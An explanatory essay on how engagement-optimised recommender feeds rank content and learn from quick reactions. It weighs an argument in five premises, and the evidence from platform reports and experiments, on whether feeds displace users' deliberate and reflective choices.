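# Recommender feedback loops and deliberate choice: how engagement-optimised feeds may shape preferences

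## How feeds learn from quick reactions, and the argument that they displace choice

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. Recommender systems fill social media feeds and rank search results, films on streaming services and goods in online shops. One example is the endless feed of short videos on TikTok, which by its own count has more than a billion monthly users. Instagram, Facebook and YouTube have similar feeds, as does Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose engineers publish unusually detailed accounts of how its feed works.

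Feeds learn mostly from things people do within seconds, such as watching, skipping and liking. If those reactions differ from what people would pick after some thought, a system that learns from them might narrow, change or replace their considered choices. This concern differs from much public criticism of feeds, which is about harmful or false content. Whether feeds have this effect depends on several separate claims, most of which are easier to judge with an understanding of how feeds work.

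### One cycle of a short-video feed

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, meaning videos that might interest that person. Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, draws on accounts the person follows and on videos similar to ones they recently engaged with. A small model that needs little computing power then cuts the pool to about 100, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description last updated in November 2025. X, formerly Twitter, gathers posts in a similar way. The company put the code for its "For You" feed online in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the documentation that X (2026) issued with a May update describes two sources. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a model that turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into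 another, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's.

A larger model then estimates how likely the person is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post. Eleven cover actions such as liking, replying, sharing, following the author, viewing a video or pausing on a post while scrolling. The other four cover signs of dislike: pressing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. Meta's predictions for Reels include the chances that the person will watch a reel for less than three seconds and that they will watch more of it than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length.

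Dwelling seems to be a recent addition to X's list. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found no sign that the earlier version of the code, which Twitter published in 2023, predicted dwelling. He was glad, because a system that optimises for involuntary attention will amplify posts people can't help staring at, even ones they would never choose to repost.

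Next the system has to turn many probabilities into one number. X's code uses a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(reaction 1) + w₂ × P(reaction 2) + … + wₙ × P(reaction n)

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight, positive for reactions the company counts as good and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. X's documentation gives no values for the weights, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose finishing a video has a weight of 1 and pressing "not interested" has a weight of −2.

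| Video | P(finish) | P(share) | P(not interested) | Score if sharing weighs 2 | Score if sharing weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

With a weight of 2 on sharing, the prank clip scores 0.70 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.64 and plays first. Raising the weight above 2.75, for example to 5, puts the repair lesson first, even though the viewer and all the predictions about them stay the same.

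So it matters a good deal who sets the weights. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* that most companies merge the predictions with formulas designed by hand. Their own system at Kuaishou learns how to merge them, but somebody still has to decide what it should learn to achieve. Live tests in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), also from Kuaishou, suggest how much that decision matters. When the model was trained on a reward that blended several objectives, comments on the main app rose by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%. With a reward based mainly on playing time, comments rose by only 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%. The two versions also learned from different samples of videos, but the engineers attributed the contrast to the rewards.

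The system then sorts the candidates by score, with some corrections. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them, for instance because they use the same sound.

The app logs what people do as they watch. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) gives an example from Kuaishou in which a viewer likes a video after 2 seconds, comments after 9, follows the creator after 16 and leaves after 18. People who do none of these things still produce data. Meta, for example, counts how often people skip a post within two seconds of opening it. The data accumulates quickly, as Kuaishou users spent an average of about 128 minutes a day on the app, according to *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper describing a dataset of their behaviour.

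Finally, the system retrains on the log. Kuaishou does this continuously, using roughly 50 billion interactions a day from more than 400 million daily users, according to *PROMISE* (2026). For Kuaishou's live streams, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes training data that arrive in a sliding window of 30 seconds. The system's next selection of videos therefore depends on how people reacted to its last selection, which creates a feedback loop.

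### What the reactions stand for

The industry calls these reactions engagement. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, define it as the actions users take on recommended items, from clicks and comments to watch time. A company may want happy users who return for years, but Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that nobody has a good way to trace that outcome back to one video shown at one moment. Engagement can be measured immediately for every item. It is also commercially useful because session length and return visits measure the attention that platforms sell to advertisers, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

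Some engagement is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of liking although the person has not stated or rated anything. Watch time is the standard example. A like is harder to classify. He and colleagues class it as explicit, and it is at least a deliberate signal, but it takes one tap and perhaps no thought. The argument that feeds displace choice depends on how quick a reaction is rather than whether it is explicit.

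Treating engagement as evidence of what people want relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that what a person wants is whatever their behaviour shows. OneRec-V2 applies this idea almost literally. It compares the time a person spent on a video with the time they spent on others of similar length. A result in the top quarter of the training batch counts as a success, unless the person pressed "dislike", which counts as a failure. All other results are left out of that stage of training.

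The alternative standard is reflective preference, or what a person would endorse wanting after thinking about it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips at a party to show how behaviour can differ from reflective preference. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

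### The argument in five premises

The case that feeds displace choice runs as follows.

1. The system learns mainly from fast responses.
2. These responses differ from what the person would choose on reflection.
3. The feedback loop amplifies the difference and narrows what the system offers.
4. Repeated exposure changes the person's tastes or beliefs.
5. The system now makes in advance selections that people once made deliberately.

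The published pipelines support premise 1 fairly well, provided it keeps the word "mainly". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook also asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, and uses the answers to move videos up or down the ranking. But few people see the question on any given day. For everyone else, a model predicts the answer, partly from existing predictions of engagement.

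Those surveys also bear on premise 2, the gap between quick reactions and considered choice. When Meta checked its earlier rules of thumb for spotting a user's interests, their precision was 48.3%, so fewer than half of the videos they picked out matched what users said. A study of 715 X users, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that fitted them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people set weights on values such as those in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, the resulting feeds diverged substantially from engagement-based feeds.

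This evidence shows that people's behaviour differs from what they say, but not what they would choose on reflection, which nobody observes directly. A survey answer given between two videos is itself a fairly quick reaction. A questionnaire about values is too general, since someone who values kindness may have good reasons for wanting to read about cruelty. Kleinberg and colleagues try to specify the gap between behaviour and reflective choice with a model in which an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control of the user.

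Premise 3 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. A loop could amplify the pull of impulsive viewing while serving an ever wider range of things to watch. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt goes beyond both claims and into premise 4, arguing that a system which favours the most lucrative of the preferences it infers will help to produce them. Platform logs alone are not enough to determine whether premise 4 is true. If someone watches more cooking videos in June than in May, they may have acquired a taste for cooking, or the feed may just have supplied more of those videos.

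Premise 5 concerns who does the selecting. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues) notes that people joining other social media services start by choosing whom to friend or follow, whereas TikTok starts by drawing inferences from signals such as how long users watch. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) makes the broader point that whoever controls how options are presented influences which ones people notice, compare and choose. However, premise 5 requires that feeds replace people's choices, which is a stronger claim than that feeds influence them.

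### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A feed can narrow what people see, change what they do, change what they want, or give them fewer occasions to choose. Each of these can happen without the others, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A feed can narrow what people see without any change in their tastes. When Kuaishou's engineers sent every request from a test group to OneRec-V2, views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on the main app and by 36.7% on its Lite version. Likes, comments and similar actions rose by 9.6% to 29.2% in the same test, but exposure could also narrow while reactions stayed the same. A viewer who would have enjoyed the new videos about as much as the established ones would keep watching, liking and skipping exactly as before, and would never find out what was missing.

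Behaviour can change even when a person's options and preferences stay the same and they still make each choice themselves. A party guest eats more chips if the host refills the bowl, even though the food on offer and the guest's liking for chips haven't changed and the guest still picks up each chip. Similarly, a Facebook "friend bubble", a small marker showing that a friend has reacted to a video, would change only behaviour if it prompted a viewer to comment on a video they would have watched anyway.

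Friend bubbles also suggest how tastes could change without narrowing. Meta's engineers report in *Friend Bubbles* (2026) that the feature exposes people to a broader range of topics and creators, and that repeated exposure seems to build sustained interest. They infer this interest from later engagement, which is weak evidence of a new taste. Preferences can also change without affecting engagement. For example, someone could come to support nuclear power after a month of videos on many subjects, and keep using the app for as long and in the same way as before.

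A feed can remove occasions to choose without changing what people watch or want. Kuaishou has offered its videos in more than one layout. According to *KuaiRand*, the click is the critical signal of interest in one of them, while viewing time takes on that role in the most commonly used layout. A click means that the person picked the video, but viewing time can accumulate on a video that nobody picked. Suppose the second layout plays, in order, the same twenty videos that a person would have clicked on in the first. They watch the same things for the same length of time and want the same things afterwards, but they no longer make the twenty choices.

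In that case premise 5 holds although premise 4 fails, because the system has made the selections without changing anyone's tastes. Premise 5 can also hold when premise 2 fails, because the system has still chosen first even if the twenty videos are exactly what the person would have chosen after careful thought. Even good studies that find stable attitudes among heavy users therefore leave part of the argument unrefuted. The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns focus on roughly this part in their critique of "algorithmic governmentality", their name for steering conduct through automated data analysis and prediction instead of through rules or persuasion addressed to people. Anyone who relies on premise 5 alone must explain what a person loses when someone else makes the selection and the result is the same. Newspaper editors and television schedulers also selected in advance,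 and few people thought that this abolished choice. However, they selected for a whole audience at once, without predicting what each reader or viewer was about to do.

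## What people click and what they want on reflection

Premise 2 is that people's quick responses differ from what they would choose on reflection. This will seem plausible to anyone who has meant to watch one video and then watched thirty. But they might also have kept watching because the videos were good, and a company that sees only what they watched has to decide which explanation is right. Kleinberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show why this is hard, even for a company that wants only to make its users happy.

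### Two selves in one session

In the model, system 1 is the user's impulsive self and system 2 is the forward-looking self. System 1 responds only to the item on the screen, and system 2's preferences are treated as the person's real ones. The names come from the psychology of fast and slow thinking, but the model requires only that one self acts before the other can intervene.

Four numbers describe the feed and its user:

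- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

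A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These have no value to system 2, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

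expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. With no pull on system 1, the user watches ten items and gains 0.5 from each, for a total utility of 5. Now suppose the company tries content that differs only in its moreishness.

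| p | Items the user wanted | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

As p rises to 5/6, sessions grow by half and the benefit to the user falls to zero. Beyond that point the user quits. At p = 0.9, for example, a visit would run to 19 items and leave the user 4 worse off, so system 2 never opens the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with going "cold turkey" and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

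The company may not notice the problem before then, because better content can also lengthen sessions. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q from 0.9 to about 0.93, the average session again lasts 14 items, but the user's utility is 7 instead of 1. More detailed records of session length may not help. The two phases follow the same kind of random process, so swapping the values of p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, but it can turn a worthwhile visit into a nearly worthless one.

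A company shouldn't necessarily remove everything that grabs attention, because content that hooks system 1 is often more enjoyable for system 2 as well. Suppose that in the same example v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user is then best off with p at about 0.68, watching 12 items for a utility of 9.7. Engagement and utility rise together up to that point. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising but utility falls, again reaching zero in the longest sessions, of about 24 items.

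Engagement can be a misleading measure of usefulness even when nobody is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the more engaging content is either more moreish or holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Without impulsive consumption (p = 0), a user consumes ten items and gets a utility of 5 from content with value per item v = 1.5 and continued interest q = 0.9. With v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, the user consumes twenty items but gets a utility of only 4, and a company that optimises for session length will choose this content.

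In the model, engagement works well as a guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A company could look for signs of trouble by asking people how satisfied they are after long and short sessions, or by counting how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. It could also insert a break, which would give people who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on.

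Offering a menu of thumbnails is a less dependable remedy. It interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail can hook it again. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is about 67%.

The model leaves out much of what the other premises concern. Each item is independent of the last, so watching one gossip clip does not lead to another, and the user's tastes never change. The model also assumes that people can predict how much good a visit will do them, so nobody in it keeps returning to an app that makes them worse off. Someone who underestimated p could keep returning to such an app.

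People who know their own weaknesses might try to train the feed by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting videos hold someone for 30 minutes and more rewarding ones for 10. A recommender that maximises viewing time would switch to the rewarding kind only if the person turned down more than two-thirds of the tempting ones. Each refusal gives up a little enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later, so the strategy is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a threshold of foresight, and that users below it end up serving the algorithm's objective. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as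 an extra click to register disinterest, lowers the threshold substantially.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The most direct evidence on whether real feeds resemble the worrying cases comes from asking people about posts that a feed selected for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

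Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If behaviour reveals what people want, participants should also have said they preferred the ranked tweets. Overall they did, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the political tweets selected by the algorithm 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed.

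The difference in content was larger. Participants judged that the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

These results support premise 2 for politics and give it much weaker support elsewhere. Still, 0.06 is a small improvement over a feed that simply put the newest tweets first, given that the algorithm predicts each user's reactions in about ten different ways. The comparison is also limited because it captured each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed didn't reflect deliberate choice alone, since people often follow accounts that an algorithm showed them earlier.

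### Whether haste explains the gap

The usual explanation for such gaps is that people react quickly. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data, especially in large volumes, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, and algorithms learn the patterns behind those responses. The Twitter audit could not test this explanation because it did not vary how quickly people reacted.

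In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues varied how rushed people were when they chose. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a selection recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that signalled race and gender, so the names carried no information about the films. In the rushed condition, people had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while in the other they had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

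In one study, people in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with a base rate of 17.8%. With more time, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the slower ones, and tested both on the same set of people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed films from own-group recommenders 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on slower choices placed them about 1 position higher.

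A second experiment, with 753 white men, makes this harder to interpret. Participants showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower for the hurried group (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the algorithms favoured own-group recommenders by 3.3 positions when trained on hurried choices and by 1.9 when trained on slower ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise and can turn a slight tendency into a visible difference in rank. This is a good reason to worry about algorithms trained on slightly biased behaviour, but weaker evidence that haste caused the bias, because the participants themselves did not show the expected pattern.

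The same team then compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranked posts from friends, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggested new friends, a choice that 300 surveyed users described as more deliberate. Interviewers watched 662 Americans go through the first 60 entries in their News Feed and recorded how much the participants wanted to see each post from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among posts that people rated equally, those from friends of their own race ranked 1.19 positions higher. The team detected no such difference in friend suggestions for the 436 people they checked.

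They repeated the audit with 200 people in India, using religion instead of race. News Feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.11 positions. Friend suggestions again showed no clear difference, though with the smaller sample the audit could have missed a moderate one.

The pattern fits the theory, but News Feed and People You May Know differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices they learn from. The interviewers also asked a different question about suggested friends. They asked how familiar the person was, and people don't necessarily want to be friends with someone familiar.

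Newer evidence from X suggests that speed is only part of the explanation. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the 715-user study that Stanford HAI summarised. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then compared these with each user's own ranking of values. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their rankings moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values the feed amplified among those same posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the rankings.

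To find out why, the researchers examined what people did over the following 24 hours. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fitted people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but according to the code Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on people's own actions are thin, with 961 labelled actions from 149 participants, and nobody has yet tested by experiment whether replies cause the mismatch.

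Writing a reply takes longer than pressing like, so if the explanation is right, the slower reaction is the more misleading one. People can think hard about how to answer a post they wish they had never seen. The company mistakes their argument for a request for more of the same. Giving more weight to slower actions would correct the error of treating impulses as preferences, but not this one.

### News feeds that young adults built themselves

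Another approach is to let people assemble a feed and compare it with one based on engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave most of the coins to reliable sources, but their reactions showed no such preference.

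This part of the study cannot establish how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and screened out those who did not. Their final sample was 20. Only 4 of the 38 people who reached that screening failed to show a gap, but this is weak evidence because the definition was loose. Participants qualified if they reacted to low-quality news and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. They had ten coins to divide among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so giving one coin is close to an even split and doesn't show that they rejected the content.

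The interviews are more informative. Participants chose one of three fictional users, such as a curious 18-year-old with no fixed party, and built that person's ideal news feed from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by the reactions they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants prioritised accuracy and a balance of views, and some also included entertainment.

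Four participants ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Two had deliberately thought like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but could not tell which sources were reliable, and asking people for their considered preferences does not solve that problem.

The comparison is also indirect. It sets what a participant thought suitable for an imaginary person against what a crowd of strangers had reacted to, so it doesn't measure what the participant clicks on or wants to see. The study shows that young adults can explain what they think a good feed would contain, and that popularity does not produce such a feed.

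### Are stated preferences any truer?

All of these studies except the film experiment compare behaviour with something people said, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. A person may tell a streaming service that they want documentaries and then watch crime shows every night. Perhaps they prefer crime shows and only wish they preferred documentaries. If the service recommended documentaries as they asked and they cancelled, that would also be evidence about their preferences.

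This objection combines two worries, the first being that people give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues guarded against this by not telling participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 participants they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. They also argue that if people had disguised their preferences, friend suggestions should have shown the distortion too. That argument is weaker, because people have little reason to lie about how familiar someone is.

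Better evidence comes from an exploratory part of the Twitter audit. When Milli and colleagues ranked the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted, hostility towards the participants' own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new ranking also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. People trying to impress a researcher would probably have rejected hostility towards both sides, so these answers look fairly sincere.

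The other worry is that people are sincere but wrong about what they want. The best reply is that their behaviour is not a consistent guide either. Someone may scroll until one in the morning and delete the app at breakfast, and revealed preference offers no way to decide which action counts. Experiments on autoplay and self-imposed limits examine such conflicts directly. The film experiment also avoids relying on stated preferences by comparing hurried choices with slower ones, which makes its mixed results more important.

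Survey answers don't necessarily show what people want. Agan and colleagues concede that we can't know someone's "true" preferences for certain, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 preferences are the ones that count. A person who enjoys an hour of silly videos after work might reasonably object to a model that counts the hour as a failure of self-control.

What people want on reflection can also depend on the occasion. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In the evening, the same person may be glad to hear those songs. Their morning request for calm music and their evening listening would then be conflicting signals, although neither would be mistaken.

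*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges the idea that satisfying preferences is what justifies recommender systems. A more moderate response is to treat people's clicks and their answers about what they want as imperfect evidence of what they would want in reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) takes this term from philosophy and proposes that algorithms could act as "thought partners" to help people get closer to that state.

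The tweet-by-tweet ratings in the Twitter audit fall well short of that standard. Participants in Kim and colleagues' hour-long interviews had more time to think, but they used it to decide what somebody else should see.

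## Whether scrolling and autoplay replace deliberate selection

A gap between what people click and what they want on reflection would matter less if they still selected items themselves, but Premise 5 is that the system increasingly selects for them. Nobody can observe deliberation directly, but some of the behaviour that goes with it can be recorded, such as searching for something, picking one item from several on the screen, or deciding to stop. Any of these can disappear while the others remain. With autoplay on, a viewer who chose a series may never decide to start episode four. A TikTok user can reject any video within a second but never compares two side by side.

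People may skip these steps without being addicted. They may be acting out of habit, meaning that past use makes further use more likely, or they may be absorbed. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) uses the term "normative dissociation" for a state of high absorption with little self-awareness, reflection or intention. A reader lost in a novel is in much the same state.

Calling scrolling and autoplay addictive is a stronger claim than saying they replace deliberate selection. *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours* (Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues) notes that the International Classification of Diseases has included gaming disorder since 2019, while other online behaviours are only candidates for recognition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, objects that if "addictive"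 just means leading to excessive use, the word might also cover books and television. That objection is fair, although *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) reports that regulators and courts have begun to act on the label. Premise 5 doesn't need the label, because people could stop choosing deliberately without being ill.

### How much viewing starts from a recommendation

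Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all of whom worked at Netflix, report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on the service, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. They cite a 2015 paper for the 80%, so that share may be out of date.

The figure is also weaker evidence on premise 5 than it seems, because Aridor and colleagues count every title on the homepage as a recommendation. A viewer who spends ten minutes looking over forty titles and then picks a documentary has chosen from alternatives, even though the system selected those forty. In a short-video feed that starts playing as soon as it opens, the system selects nearly everything and the viewer can only accept or skip.

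Aridor and colleagues also ran an experiment on about 8.6 million people. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some subscribers while others received every improvement its engineers released. The researchers recorded whether the first thing each person played in a session came from recommendations, a search, a saved list or something the person had already started. The improvements raised the share that came from recommendations by 0.5%, which would take a share of 80%, for example, to 80.4%.

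This only weakly supports premise 5. The effect is small, though it came from just two months of engineering. Fewer searches could also mean that people found what they wanted sooner, since those who see a good film on the homepage have no reason to search for one.

Recommendations may also affect whether people keep watching. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 university students used a video platform for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The researchers kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same, and varied only how the system chose recommendations for the page where a video plays. The results suggested that this affected both how long students watched a video and whether they went on to another. The students selected videos explicitly, so a recommender may be able to prolong a session even when viewers click on each video themselves. Because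 the trial was so small, it is better evidence that the platform works than of how large the effect is.

### Limits, payments and the decision to stop

The best evidence on stopping comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then ran two experiments on the same people.

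In one experiment, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately once they reached it. They therefore had to decide in advance how much use was enough. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

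In the other experiment, a randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The lasting effect suggests that part of people's use is habit.

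Allcott and colleagues combine these results in a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. By a self-control problem they mean that people use the apps more than they would have chosen to in advance. In the model, use also builds up a stock of habit:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much habit carries over. More habit leads to more use, so removing temptation reduces use directly and then further as the habit weakens.

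A simplified calculation illustrates the second effect. Suppose people ignore future habits when they decide how long to spend on an app, and each unit of habit adds k minutes of use. The first assumption is close to what the experiment found, since people who knew the payments were coming hardly cut back beforehand.

- The 56-minute cut reduced use by 19 minutes in the next period, so kρ = 19/56, or about 0.34.
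- One period later the reduction was 12 minutes. In the model this equals 19 × (ρ + kρ), so ρ is about 0.29.
- If someone permanently uses the apps for one minute less, the weaker habit eventually removes another kρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, or about 0.48. That reduction weakens the habit further, and so on.
- The 22 minutes from the limit tool therefore grow to 22/(1 − 0.48), or about 42 minutes a day.

The full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, puts the share at about one-third.

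The 22-minute effect was measured, whereas the 48-minute estimate depends on the model. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with people who had answered an advertisement. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool would have had less effect if their surveys had not walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. However, they assume that the tool removes self-control problems completely, and most of their alternative assumptions produce larger estimates.

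A bigger difficulty for premise 5 is that the app recorded how long people used each service but not what they saw there. The total includes time spent messaging friends and reading web pages people had searched for. The experiment shows that people often stay longer than they planned, but not that a recommender caused them to.

It also shows that people mostly know this will happen. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People who had the limit tool would have given up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. So people usually seem to expect long sessions and have them despite preferring shorter ones, rather than being tricked by an app into sessions that surprise them.

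### What autoplay changes

Autoplay makes continuing the default, since the next episode starts unless the viewer intervenes. For *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular Netflix users, who often wanted entertainment to manage their mood. The users described features that encouraged them to watch more than they had planned and to watch things they might not have watched otherwise.

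Schaffner and another team then tested autoplay in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), with 76 Netflix users in the United States. Turning autoplay off significantly reduced average daily viewing and session length. Participants, who did not know these results, were split on whether autoplay's effects outweighed its benefits.

The experiment is useful because little changes except that people must press a button to watch another episode. The same programmes are still available. If people then watch less, some of their earlier viewing must have depended on autoplay. This supports premise 5 with respect to stopping.

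The Netflix experiment doesn't show that participants were better off watching less. Small obstacles also put people off things they would enjoy, and some participants evidently thought autoplay was worth having. When autoplay continues a series the viewer picked, as it often does, it takes over the decision to keep watching but not the choice of what to watch. A short-video feed takes over both, so the Netflix result may understate the effect of such a feed, but the experiment can't show by how much.

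### Losing track while scrolling

An endless feed lacks the stopping points that a newspaper has at the bottom of each page. Amanda Baughan and colleagues studied dissociation on Twitter and looked for ways to restore them. *Design Frictions on Social Media* describes one of their ideas, which was to let people read from custom lists that nudge them once they have run out of new posts. The paper also reports a study by Monge and De Russis in which people felt more in control of their social media use when they were nudged for scrolling too fast.

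*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) found that showing people a live view of their own faces interrupted their scrolling. The researchers invited 84 people to a laboratory with cushions and blankets and told them to watch as many YouTube Shorts as they liked within 30 minutes. A person's face gives no information about whether the next video is any good, so the interruption looks more like a return of self-awareness than a better-informed choice. But each version of the test had only 21 participants, and people who know that researchers are studying them may already be unusually self-aware.

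Outside the laboratory, participants in a Facebook study, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), also reported often losing track of time or forgetting what they had come to do. They wanted reminders, but some thought blocking Facebook entirely was too inflexible because they also had good reasons to use it. More than half said the news feed didn't give them what they wanted.

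People sometimes want to be absorbed in what they watch, and *Design Frictions on Social Media* treats absorption as a problem only when it reduces people's volition and sense of control. Most of this research therefore relies on asking people how much control they felt, but someone can feel in control while accepting whatever the feed shows next.

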